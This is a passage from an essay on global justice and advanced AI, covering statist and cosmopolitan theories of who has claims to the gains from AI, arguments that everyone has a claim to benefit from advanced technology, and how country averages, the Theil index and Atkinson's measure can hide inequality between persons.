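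An individualist can also question whether a nation decides how much its population grows. Couples decide how many children to have, often without reliable contraception, and sometimes the woman has little say. Rawls excludes those cases by stipulating that the women hold their values freely. Elsewhere in the book, he describes how the Indian state of Kerala expanded women's education, property and political participation. Its birth rate then fell without coercion from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, below China's. Where high birth rates result from women's lack of power, it would be perverse to reduce their daughters' shares because the nation supposedly chose to grow.

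The objection still has some force, and transformative AI could strengthen it. In an economy that runs on human labour, most children grow up to produce a good deal, so a larger population eventually produces more in total. If AI systems do most of the work, each additional person still has a claim on the fund but adds much less output. Anyone who proposes equal payments therefore needs to say what happens as the number of recipients changes. This is a reason to plan the fund's growth, or perhaps to pay part of each share as schooling and health care, but only a weak reason to count countries instead of people.

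### Shared authority, coercion and reciprocity

Philosophers in the second group start from individuals, so their argument doesn't depend on peoples having preferences or responsibilities. They can accept ethical individualism and still limit equal shares to fellow citizens, much as a doctor can think all patients matter equally and still have special duties to her own.

These writers need some fact about fellow citizens that creates a duty of equality and doesn't hold between strangers. Thomas Nagel, Michael Blake and Andrea Sangiovanni each propose a different one.

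Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) appeals to shared authority. Its argument has four premises:

1. A state forces its laws on its members, who mostly can't avoid them.
2. It does so in their name. Citizens are supposed to accept the laws as their own, so each is in a sense an author of the system as well as subject to it.
3. People in that position are entitled to a justification for the inequalities the system produces.
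4. No institution stands in this relation to everyone in the world. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) result from bargains between governments.

Nagel concludes that citizens of different states don't owe each other economic justice. He thinks they do have humanitarian duties, so rich people must still help those who are starving or in danger. But if a Swiss nurse earns many times what a Malawian nurse earns, he doesn't consider that an injustice between them.

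Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reply by distinguishing weak statism, the claim that only a state gives rise to duties of equality, from strong statism, the claim that without a state there are only humanitarian duties. They attribute the strong claim to Nagel and argue that someone can reject it while accepting the weak one. The WTO makes rules that affect people's livelihoods, and "opting out is not a real option" because a country that refused the rules would lose access to markets it needs. The rule-makers therefore owe the people affected what Cohen and Sabel call inclusion, which requires rules and procedures that take account of everyone's interests. Inclusion demands more than famine relief but less than equal incomes. Nagel can't easily exclude this middle position, since his second premise explains why equality might need a state but not why every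 lesser form of fairness would.

Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objects that Nagel's argument rests on a perverse principle. A government that ruled by force alone, and never claimed to act in its subjects' name, would seem to escape the demands of justice that apply to a government that did. Nagel could interpret "in their name" broadly enough to cover such regimes, but a broader interpretation is more likely to cover some international institutions too.

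Blake's argument from coercion starts with the premise that everyone, everywhere, is entitled to the conditions of an autonomous life. Coercion threatens autonomy, so anyone who coerces people must justify it to each of them. A state's laws of property, contract and tax are coercive, and they also determine who ends up with how much. The state must therefore justify the resulting shares to the people who get least, and they could reasonably reject large inequalities that do nothing for them. Foreigners can demand enough for an autonomous life, but not a share equal to a citizen's, because they aren't subject to those laws.

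Abizadeh replies that states also coerce foreigners, by keeping them out. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), he argues that foreigners subject to a border regime have a right to help decide it. Miller rejects that conclusion and disputes Abizadeh's account of coercion. Even if borders do coerce foreigners, it's unclear that this gives them a claim to equal income, because the natural remedy for unjustified exclusion is admission or a say in the rules. Still, borders help determine incomes. A Malawian nurse who could move to Zurich would earn far more, so Blake can't treat border control as irrelevant to economic shares.

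Caney rejects both of Blake's arguments for confining equality to the state, one based on the duty to justify coercion and the other on the material conditions that democracy needs. Valentini (2009), in *Coercion & Global Justice*, accepts that coercion matters but looks for a position between statism and cosmopolitanism. She holds that different kinds of coercion call for different principles, so the world economy may need its own standards.

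Sangiovanni thinks duties of egalitarian justice arise from reciprocity rather than coercion. He argues that if a state's police and courts lost all power to enforce the law, but people went on obeying it and paying their taxes, they would still owe each other a fair distribution. People can earn a living from their talents only because others maintain a system that provides physical security and stable property rights. Citizens and residents maintain it by obeying the law, paying taxes and taking part in public life. Those who benefit owe them a fair return, which he takes to mean egalitarian shares. Foreigners don't maintain the system, so they have no claim to such shares. International institutions create duties too, but only over the collective goods they produce.

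This argument depends heavily on facts about who maintains the institutions people rely on. *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (2016) grants Sangiovanni's moral premise, rejects his empirical one, and argues for egalitarian obligations across borders. A surgeon in Boston relies on foreign governments to enforce patents, protect shipping and control epidemics. Sangiovanni can reply that these contributions are small compared with those of her fellow citizens, but then the difference between compatriots and foreigners is a matter of degree.

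### Do global institutions already create duties of equality?

Charles Beitz and, in his early work, Thomas Pogge argued that Rawls's own premises lead to a global difference principle. Rawls applied his principles to a society's basic structure, the main institutions that divide the benefits of cooperation. Beitz and Pogge replied that international trade and its rules also divide such benefits, but worldwide. On their view, nationality is "just one further deep contingency", in Pogge's phrase, and justifies unequal prospects no better than race or social class does.

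Brian Barry found Beitz's argument unconvincing, because people have traded since prehistory without forming a single society with their trading partners. The comparison is a little unfair to Beitz, since ancient trade involved nothing like modern patent law. But Barry was right that a large volume of trade is not enough by itself to create a single society.

Pogge later made a different argument that doesn't need a global difference principle. International rules let whoever controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name, however badly they treat the inhabitants. This rewards people for seizing power, and Pogge concludes that rich states, which uphold the rules, are harming the poor and not just failing to help them. Critics question whether anyone can trace so much poverty to these rules, or show that changing them would greatly reduce it.

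Abizadeh questions whether the absence of a global basic structure means there are no global duties of equality. Justice might require a basic structure in the way that a duty to keep a promise requires a promise, in which case there is no duty without one. Or it might require one in the way that a fair trial requires a court. If a town has no court, the accused still has a claim to a fair trial, and the town has to set up a court. Abizadeh argues that if the basic structure matters because it makes cooperation fair, it resembles the court, so the absence of global institutions would be a reason to build them. If it matters because it coerces people or profoundly affects their lives, he thinks a global basic structure already exists.

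Caney goes further and denies that equality depends on institutions. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one prosperous and one very poor. If a person from each has the same abilities and needs and works equally hard, he sees no reason why one should be entitled to more. The usual counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Blake, is an Atlantis that rises from the sea into a perfectly just world. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make them significantly richer than the average person. It seems strange that the world should become unjust as soon as anyone notices the Atlanteans. The two examples prompt opposite intuitions mostly because the worse-off people are desperate in the first and comfortable in the second, which suggests that poverty troubles most people more than inequality does.

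### If a few countries supplied most of the world's work

Suppose AI systems owned and run in a few countries, with 400 million inhabitants between them, did most of the world's work and earned a surplus of $40 trillion a year. An equal division would give each person $100,000 a year if it covered only those countries, and $5,000 if it covered all eight billion people in the world. Giving each of the poorest billion an extra $1,000 a year would cost $1 trillion, or 2.5 per cent of the surplus.

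On Nagel's view, people in the supplier countries have claims of justice against one another, and everyone else has a humanitarian claim that the suppliers could meet quite cheaply. Dependence on foreign AI would not change this by itself. If a foreign system decided who got a hospital bed in Lima, it would do so under Peru's authority, so Peru's government would have to answer for the result. Stronger claims would arise only if a shared authority came to govern AI in everyone's name. An uncomfortable implication for a theory of justice is that the supplier countries would then have a reason never to create one.

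Blake's view would depend on how the suppliers used their power. A country that can shut down another's hospitals and payrolls within a day could obviously coerce it. Blake could respond that such threats should be ruled out, perhaps with guaranteed supply, rather than that the profits should be divided equally. But if the supplier's terms of service came to determine what people in the importing country could own, sell and earn, those terms would do much of what Blake thinks property and tax law do. It would then be harder to deny those people an equal claim.

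If machines do most of the work, citizens of the supplier countries contribute less through their labour, although they still obey the law and support the state. The AI companies' foreign income also depends on other countries enforcing their contracts, copyrights and patents. By Sangiovanni's own standard, people abroad would be helping to maintain the property system that makes the companies rich, and could ask for a fair return.

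Rawls would have to revise the most. His pastoral country could always decide to start saving, but a country whose workers compete with cheap foreign AI may have little income to save and nothing competitive to invest in. Rawls accepted that inequality is unjust when it corrupts relations between peoples, and Cohen points out in his notes that Rawls was willing to correct the distributive effects of cooperative trade organisations. So a Rawlsian could demand secure access to AI on fair terms, and a real say in the rules, for peoples that already have decent institutions. Cohen and Sabel's idea of inclusion would support similar demands on behalf of the people affected, though neither view would automatically require $5,000 for everyone.

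Beitz's global difference principle could require more or less than $5,000 for the worst off, depending on how much a given division reduced the surplus. Caney's egalitarianism would apply even if the supplier countries traded with nobody, as in the Atlantis example. The important difference is that an Atlantean who gives away a diamond no longer has it, whereas a vaccine design or a trained AI model can be copied without the owner losing it, though running the model still takes computing power. Someone who would let the Atlanteans keep their diamonds might reasonably think differently about designs and models that can be copied.

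## Whether every person has a claim to benefit from advanced technology

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations, hiding the instrument in bags and under drapes while they worked. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, and doctors began to adopt it within a decade. By contrast, when Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use the patent free of charge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who tell both stories, put the lives the belt has saved in the United States alone at 250,000 to 350,000.

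Most people would say the Chamberlens did something wrong by keeping their obstetric forceps secret, but it's harder to say whom they wronged. A woman who died in childbirth in Lyon in 1680 had no contract with them and had not helped invent the forceps. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people in her position have a claim to benefit from such technology, and they give five arguments, with AI as their main modern case.

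### What the claim is

The central thesis of a paper published in July 2026 is that, for advanced technologies, "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". The paper also expresses this by saying that such technologies "belong to the world", but it defines the phrase as something weaker than ownership. It doesn't entitle anyone to sell their share of an AI model or to switch the model off.

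The claim covers every person, including people who did nothing to create the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's definition of material benefit implies that it is a claim to more than an opportunity. A farmer in Malawi whose village has no phone signal gains nothing from being free to subscribe to an AI service. The claim also differs from a claim to a say in how the technology is governed. The farmer could get free medical advice from an AI system without anyone asking her opinion of it, or sit on a citizens' panel about AI and gain nothing materially. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have a claim to a say as well, but their arguments are about material benefit.

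The claim is *pro tanto*, meaning it has weight but other considerations can outweigh it. It doesn't specify how much each person should get or require equal shares.

### Human rights and essential goods

The claim has some basis in international declarations. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, obliged the states that joined it to recognise a similar right.

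The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the United Nations body that monitors that treaty, interprets the right broadly. Its *General comment No. 25* (2020) counts as benefits the material results of science, such as vaccines and fertilisers, as well as scientific knowledge and the part science plays in forming critical citizens. It also includes a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science. But the comment does not bind governments, and *Innovating in uncharted terrain* (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann) describes the right to science as neglected.

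A declaration shows what governments once agreed to, which doesn't prove that they were right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore argue from people's needs:

1. Everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, health care and schooling.
2. If a technology is necessary for securing those essentials, or is the best feasible way to secure them, people whose rights are unmet have a claim to benefit from it.
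3. Advanced technologies, perhaps soon including AI, meet that condition.

They concede that AI is not yet *necessary* for most people's rights. They rely more on the claim that it is the best feasible way to secure those rights, and cite mobile phones, which have supported livelihoods, education and public health in poor countries without requiring institutional reform first. The precedent is encouraging, but a system that correctly recommends an antibiotic is little use to a clinic that has none. The third premise therefore probably has to be established separately for each use of AI.

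It is unclear who must provide the technology, since human rights traditionally place duties on a person's own state first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when that state can't or won't act, the duty passes to others who can, who may include those who control a powerful technology.

Supporters of the argument from basic needs accept that it is "capped", meaning that it gives people no further claim once those needs are met. But the cap can rise, because what counts as a decent minimum depends on what is possible at the time. Nobody had a right to antibiotics in 1900, for example, because they had not yet been developed. If AI makes good individual tutoring cheap, access to it might become part of a basic education.

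*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) defines the minimum differently, using the capabilities approach of the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what each person is actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each. The approach measures capabilities rather than resources because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A blind student and a sighted one, for example, may learn very different amounts from the same tablet.

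Sahebi and Formosa also consider people harmed by the making of AI, such as miners exposed to toxic metals and poorly paid workers who label traumatic material for AI companies without mental health support. A miner whose health suffers can complain that companies are pushing him below the threshold, which is a stronger complaint than that they have failed to help him. Other people only miss out on AI's benefits. More than half of online content is in English, and in tests from 2023 ChatGPT did worse in languages with little online text, such as Javanese.

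Following Nussbaum, they argue that rich states have a duty to give a substantial part of their income to poorer ones, and that multinational companies have a duty to promote capabilities wherever they operate. Their evidence shows that AI puts "downward pressure" on capabilities, but they don't estimate how many people it pushes below a threshold, and they admit that thresholds are hard to set. They also note that some of the mining harms apply equally to fridges and televisions. Like a claim based on human rights, a claim based on capabilities ends once a person is securely above the thresholds.

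### Beneficence

Another argument for sharing the gains from AI is that doing so would do a great deal of good. The strong form of this argument relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must bring about the best overall outcome they can. Under this theory, a developer acts wrongly if it enriches a few people when it could instead raise living standards for billions. Many philosophers reject the theory because it demands too much or permits sacrificing some people for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore offer a weaker premise, that people ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if they can do so while giving up little.

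Advanced AI is extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost relative to the gain matters most. This reply gives up much of what made the weaker premise attractive. If a company could do $2 trillion worth of good by giving up $100 billion, the cost would be only 5 per cent of the benefit, but few people would call $100 billion a small cost. A premise that treats it as small demands almost as much as consequentialism does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers think absolute cost always matters, and say that this view needs more scrutiny.

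The argument is stronger when applied to letting more people use a model that already exists. Suppose it costs $3 a year to give one more person a basic service. Serving a billion poor people would cost $3 billion a year, which a company with annual profits of $100 billion could afford fairly easily.

Economic growth could make the cost of giving everyone a share smaller relative to income. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a world so rich that 5 per cent of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. They argue that for a state that rich, it might not matter much whether it gives away 0.1 per cent of its income or 10 per cent, as long as it gives something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

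Beneficence extends beyond meeting basic needs, since making comfortable people's lives better is also good. But the reason to help weakens as the people who would benefit become better off.

### The lottery of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it is unfair for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if this is unfair, those who can make life chances fairer have some responsibility to do so. Since access to technologies like electricity strongly affects people's chances, this responsibility extends to sharing the benefits of such technologies.

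Some critics object that luck arguments leave out the causes of global inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see this as an advantage here, because economic historians can't refute an argument that makes no claims about causes.

Proponents of sharing technology, and not just money, argue that technology shapes opportunities for decades and that rich countries are not transferring enough money anyway. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because AI companies could send money even if governments won't, and a family in Niger might well prefer $200 to an AI subscription. People have a claim to better chances in life because the circumstances they are born into are unfair. Technology will often be a good way to provide those chances, but that depends on the alternatives.

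A more basic objection is that bad luck can be unfair without creating a duty for anyone. An earthquake may be terrible luck for a village, but a libertarian such as Robert Nozick would deny that people who didn't cause it can be forced to pay for repairs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders may keep their position, since most people treat fairness as a strong reason for action. They add that justice can have several grounds, so the case need not rest on luck alone.

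A person's claim to benefit from advanced technology doesn't end when their basic needs are met. A Portuguese child with good health care and schooling could still have worse prospects than a Norwegian child for reasons neither of them chose. She would have a complaint, though a much weaker one than a child in Niger has.

### The global tree of knowledge

Modern AI relies on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and the text that people have put online, so no company could have built it from nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call these shared resources the global tree of knowledge, and base two separate arguments on them.

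One argument concerns *past knowledge*. People have kept up science over many generations for common benefit, so those who draw on it should give something back. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar norm among scientists. The usual way to contribute is to publish results, but some AI research may be too dangerous to publish, and publication alone may not be enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore suggest that developers also invest their returns in the health and education of people who will support science in future. They cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who might have become important inventors if they had grown up with the means to do so.

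Nozick gave the best-known objection to debts of this kind. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and stories. One resident enjoys listening but never asked for it. Nozick thinks the resident has no obligation to spend a day broadcasting when his turn comes. Otherwise, people could impose debts on one another by handing out benefits nobody had requested.

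Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply by distinguishing *passive* from *active* benefit. The resident benefits passively, because the music reaches him whatever he does. AI developers are more like a neighbour who records the broadcasts and sells them, because they deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and use it to make products.

This is a good reply to Nozick's example, but actively using common knowledge can't be enough to create a debt to everyone. An engineer who uses trigonometry to design a bridge also uses common knowledge deliberately and for profit, and most people would think she has done her part if she pays her taxes and builds a safe bridge. The scale of AI training may matter, and so may the fact that some of the training material came from living writers, whose work now competes with AI products. But their complaint would be a reason to pay those writers in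 particular.

Nozick was also asking whether others may *force* the resident to contribute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the resident might have a duty of fairness even if nobody may enforce it. A duty that nobody may enforce would justify asking AI companies for donations but wouldn't by itself justify taxing them.

Their other argument, from *present contributions*, is that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back. AI depends on miners, teachers, power workers, people who produce data, and taxpayers who fund universities. Many of these people have already received wages, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the wages fairly reflect their contributions.

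This argument doesn't easily cover everyone, since a toddler or a fisherman on a remote island has contributed little or nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that because nobody can trace the contributions in detail, the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. That is a sensible reason to include the fisherman in a payment scheme, but it doesn't show that he has a claim. To establish a claim, they suggest adding the premise that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, which would entitle him to a return on the minerals in the chips.

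Claims based on contribution do not depend on need, so they do not stop at a minimum. They are met when people have received a fair return on what they contributed. A well-paid German physics teacher may have contributed more than a starving child, and so may be due more.

### Global economic institutions

The last of the five arguments starts from the view of Beitz and others that a world economy with shared rules and far-reaching effects on people's lives must meet standards of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the world economy falls far short of even modest standards, since about 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted, so they don't need to settle how demanding the standards are. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares some responsibility for correcting it, and those with more power may have a larger share.

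Someone could accept this argument and still say that the way to fix unfair trade rules is to change them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that such reforms matter. But AI developers benefit from the same system, which may give them a special reason to help fix it, and they control a technology that could greatly change living standards.

Principles of justice differ on when a person's claim to benefit from advanced technology ends. If justice requires only a decent minimum, the claim ends once the person has that minimum. On Caney's egalitarian view, it continues well beyond that point.

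### Exposure to risk

Bostrom and colleagues give a different reason for universal benefit. They describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a machine far more intelligent than any human and it destroys humanity, she dies too. She shares the risk without agreeing to it, so fairness requires that she receive some of the gains if things go well.

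They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when compensation after the event would be impossible. Suppose an AI project has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll is eight million, but if the disaster happens, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation has to come beforehand or from the gains if the project succeeds.

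The principle leaves open how to price the risk. One method is to ask people how much money they would want for accepting it. A Californian might ask for $10,000, while the girl's parents, who have much less money, might settle for $100. Paying those amounts would mean valuing her life at a hundredth of the Californian's. Anyone who thinks each person matters equally should prefer equal compensation for an equal chance of death, or even more for the girl, who has had less of life.

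Compensation is not the same as consent. Her parents might refuse the gamble at any price, and paying them would not then make it acceptable to impose it.

If people have a claim to benefit from AI because its development puts them at risk, that claim doesn't depend on need, so wealthy people have it too. But it may not cover everyone. Bostrom and colleagues apply it at least to everyone alive during the dangerous transition, but a child born after the danger has passed would need another basis for a claim. They also warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they give others, could discourage useful research.

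### What developers may keep

Article 27 also protects inventors, because its second paragraph gives authors a right to the "moral and material interests" that result from their scientific, literary or artistic work. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 17* (2005) distinguishes this human right from most intellectual property rights. It belongs to human creators, as individuals or in groups, so an AI company can't invoke it for itself, although its researchers might.

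Several of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's own arguments also support rewards for developers. If bad luck gives people a claim to help, effort and skill may entitle them to what they earn. If contributors deserve a return, major contributors may deserve a larger one. They do reject a moral right to *exclusive* benefit. They doubt that working on something can by itself oblige everyone else to keep away from it, especially when many others helped make it possible.

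There is also a practical reason to reward developers, whether they are companies or researchers. Suppose a project costs $20 billion and has a one in five chance of earning $500 billion. Otherwise it earns nothing. If the government let a successful developer recover only its $20 billion and took the rest, investors would expect to get back $4 billion on average, so they wouldn't invest. They would break even on average if the government took 80 per cent of the $500 billion, so it would have to take less than that to attract them. A fair return therefore has to allow for the projects that fail, but in this example it still leaves a great deal to share.

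Patents are meant to strike a similar balance. A modern patent would have let the Chamberlens profit from their forceps for about twenty years in return for publishing the design. General comment No. 25 accepts that patents encourage research but notes that high prices can put essential medicines out of poor people's reach. It recommends compulsory licensing where necessary, so that others can make a patented drug without the owner's permission, and suggests rewarding successful research in ways that don't depend on sales.

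### Persons, communities and nations as claimants

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone has a claim, but they don't ask whether each argument could also give a claim to a group. The classification below is an independent analysis that goes beyond their paper. It includes historical injustice, which they mention as a further possible ground but don't develop.

| Ground | Who holds the claim | Does it end once basic needs are met? |
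|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Each person whose rights are unmet | Yes, though the minimum can rise |
| Capabilities | Each person below a threshold | Yes, at the thresholds |
| Beneficence | Perhaps nobody in particular | No |
| Lottery of birth | Each person with worse prospects | No |
| Past knowledge | Those who carry on the practice, perhaps everyone | No |
| Present contributions | Contributors, including communities and perhaps states | No |
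| Global institutions | Persons or peoples, depending on the theory | Depends on the principle |
| Exposure to risk | Each person exposed | No |
| Historical injustice | Descendants, communities or nations | No |

Beneficence gives the least support to the claim that every person is entitled to benefit from advanced technology. It supports a duty to benefit people, but showing that anyone is entitled to the benefit takes a further argument. A millionaire may have a duty to give to charity without any particular charity having a right to her money. Similarly, a developer who fails to share the gains may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

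Claims based on rights or on the luck of birth belong to individual people. A girl who has no access to a clinic has a claim even if her country's health system is good on average. The luck of birth also includes more than the country someone is born in. A child of a rich family in Lagos may have better prospects than a child of a poor family in Ohio, so paying Nigeria but not Ohio would be a crude way to correct for luck.

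A group can have a claim to the gains because it contributed to the technology. Suppose a small community spends twenty years recording its elders' speech, and a company uses the archive to build a translation system. It seems natural to pay the community rather than divide the return among the individual speakers, because organising and preserving the archive was collective work. A state that funded the basic research behind AI might have a similar claim, though presumably on behalf of the taxpayers who supplied the money.

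Historical injustice is the hardest case. Suppose an empire took a kingdom's mineral wealth a century ago and used it to build the industries that later produced AI. The people it robbed are dead. Giving their claim to the country that succeeded the kingdom would exclude the grandchildren of people who emigrated, while giving it to descendants would exclude recent immigrants, even though they live with the poor roads and schools that the theft left behind. A nation may be the only claimant that has existed throughout, which is a reason to let it bring the claim. An ethical individualist could accept this but would insist that the payment improve the lives of people living now.

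### Why benefits may come through states

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their claim largely "mechanism agnostic". It sets a standard for judging arrangements, but which ones meet it is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the technology. Companies might give a product away, subsidise it or sell it cheaply enough that price isn't a barrier. Governments might provide services or redistribute the profits, perhaps through a body such as the proposed Windfall Trust. Markets have spread consumer AI quickly, but they do less for people who lack electricity or whose needs don't attract investment.

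They explicitly allow benefits to reach people indirectly, through states or other intermediaries. If Malawi's government buys a system that helps nurses recognise pneumonia, and the farmer's son recovers because of it, she has benefited materially without using AI herself. General comment No. 25 similarly calls for the benefits of science to be shared with developing countries, poor communities and groups with special needs, while the right itself belongs to everyone.

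The claim still bears on whether results are just. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider an arrangement presumptively unjust if it ignores anyone's claim to benefit. If Malawi's government installs the system only in private hospitals in the capital, the country has the technology, but the farmer's claim remains unmet.

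## What country averages show and hide

A country's average income is its total income divided by its population. Malawi's average would rise if AI made a few owners of private hospitals rich and did nothing for anyone else. Yet most forecasts of AI's effect on the world economy report only national totals or averages. These figures are a reasonable guide to people's lives if most incomes rise and fall roughly with the average, which economists can check in several ways.

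### Three measures of world inequality

People who say the world is becoming more equal may mean any of three things, which the economist Branko Milanovic calls Concepts 1, 2 and 3 in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (2024).

Concept 1 takes each country's average income and counts every country once, so Luxembourg matters as much as India. Concept 2 weights these averages by population, as if everyone had their country's average income. Concept 3 uses each person's own income.

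Concepts 1 and 2 can give very different results. When China grew quickly after 1978, at least a fifth of humanity moved closer to the average income of rich countries, which did much to reduce inequality under Concept 2. Under Concept 1, China's rise counted no more than a similar rise in a country of a million people. Inequality under Concept 1 also changes when a country splits in two, even if nobody's life changes.

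Concept 2 looks more individualist because it counts each person once, but it assigns everyone their country's average income, which is wrong for nearly all of them. Only Concept 3 measures what an ethical individualist cares about, and it is the hardest to calculate. National accounts are enough for the first two concepts, but the third needs household surveys of income or spending (Milanovic 2007).

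### A world of fifty people

A hypothetical world with two countries shows how far the measures can diverge. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, 10 people | 10 people on 40 | 1 owner on 240, 9 workers on 30 |
| Country B, 40 people | 40 people on 4 | 4 owners on 30, 36 workers on 3 |
| Average income in A | 40 | 51 |
| Average income in B | 4 | 5.7 |
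| Ratio of the averages | 10 | 8.9 |

Every worker in both countries has lost a quarter of their income, so 45 of the 50 people are poorer than before. The averages show only that both countries have become richer and that the poorer one is catching up.

These incomes have to be real, meaning adjusted for changes in prices. If they were not adjusted and AI had also made everything 25 per cent cheaper, a worker on 30 could buy what she used to buy with 40, and no worker would be worse off. Whether AI has made workers poorer therefore depends on prices as well as wages.

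The averages show that each government could compensate the losers but not whether it has, as with the call-centre worker in Manila. A's owner gained 200 and its workers lost 90 in total, so a tax of 90 on the owner would restore every worker's old income and leave the owner with 150, up from 40. In B, taxing away 36 of the owners' gain of 104 would be enough.

### Splitting inequality with the Theil index

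The Theil index, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, puts a number on inequality. If *n* people have incomes *x* and the average is *μ*, the index is

*T* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*/*μ*) ln(*x*/*μ*)

where Σ means adding up over everybody. The index is zero when everyone has the same income and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when one person has everything.

Economists like this index because it splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them:

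*T* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) + Σ *s* *T*<sub>c</sub>

The sums run over countries, *s* is a country's share of world income, *p* is its share of world population, and *T*<sub>c</sub> is the Theil index among its people. The first sum is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their country's average income. The second adds up the inequality inside each country, weighted by the country's share of world income.

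Before AI, country A has 20 per cent of the people and 71.4 per cent of the income. The between-country part is 0.714 × ln(0.714/0.2) + 0.286 × ln(0.286/0.8), or about 0.62. Incomes are equal within each country, so this is also the total.

After AI, A's share of income slips to 69.1 per cent, and the between-country part falls to about 0.56. But the index is now 0.45 inside A and 0.57 inside B. Weighted by income shares, these contribute 0.49, which brings the total to about 1.05. Under Milanovic's three concepts, the same change looks like this:

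| Theil index | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1, countries counted equally | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Concept 2, countries weighted by population | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Concept 3, all persons | 0.62 | 1.05 |

So a fund that judged its success by inequality between countries would report progress even though inequality between people had risen by about 70 per cent.

The Theil index is also limited because it measures only relative differences. It wouldn't change if every income doubled, and it would fall to zero if a disaster left all fifty people with an income of 3. Someone who also cares about how people are doing needs a measure that takes account of how much they have as well as the gaps between them.

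### Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed such a measure in 1970. His *equally distributed equivalent income* is the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The formula is

((1/*n*) × Σ *x*^(1−*ε*))^(1/(1−*ε*))

and the number *ε* expresses how much the person making the judgement dislikes inequality. When *ε* is 0, the result is the ordinary average. When *ε* is 1, the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place, which means multiplying all *n* incomes together and taking the *n*th root.

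If a worker is on 3 and an owner is on 30, an extra dollar for the worker counts 10^*ε* times as much as one for the owner. The two dollars count equally when *ε* is 0, but the worker's counts about three times as much when *ε* is 0.5 and ten times as much when it is 1. People might choose a high value because they think money does less for the rich, because they give priority to the worse off, or for both reasons.

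| *ε* | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 40 | 51.0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 42.0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 40 | 36.9 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 32.9 | 4 | 3.3 |

AI has made things worse in both countries if *ε* is 1 or above, but slightly better in both if *ε* is 0.5, even though nine in ten people have lost a quarter of their income. The result changes from better to worse at an *ε* of about 0.66 in A and 0.79 in B.

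Atkinson's measure therefore doesn't prove that the change is bad. A utilitarian who thought that money loses its value only slowly as people get richer could look at the whole distribution and still approve of the change. But someone who looks only at the average has in effect set *ε* to zero. This treats a dollar for the owner as worth as much as a dollar for a worker with a tenth of the income, which hardly anyone believes when asked directly.

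### In defence of averages

Economists still use country averages mainly because the data are available. National accounts give GDP per person every year for almost every country, while surveys are less complete. Milanovic's recent series on inequality between persons covers eight years from 1988 to 2018, and the 2018 data come from 123 surveys covering 91 per cent of the world's population. *All the Ginis* (Milanovic 2026) collects 6,762 measures of inequality within 183 countries and territories since 1950. That is an average of 37 for each place over 75 years, and different sources can cover the same year.

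Country averages have also tracked world inequality well in the recent past. When Milanovic plots Concept 2 inequality, which is calculated from GDP per person, next to inequality among all persons, the two move very similarly. World inequality fell after the late 1980s mostly because average incomes rose in Asia, so the fall was visible in the averages.

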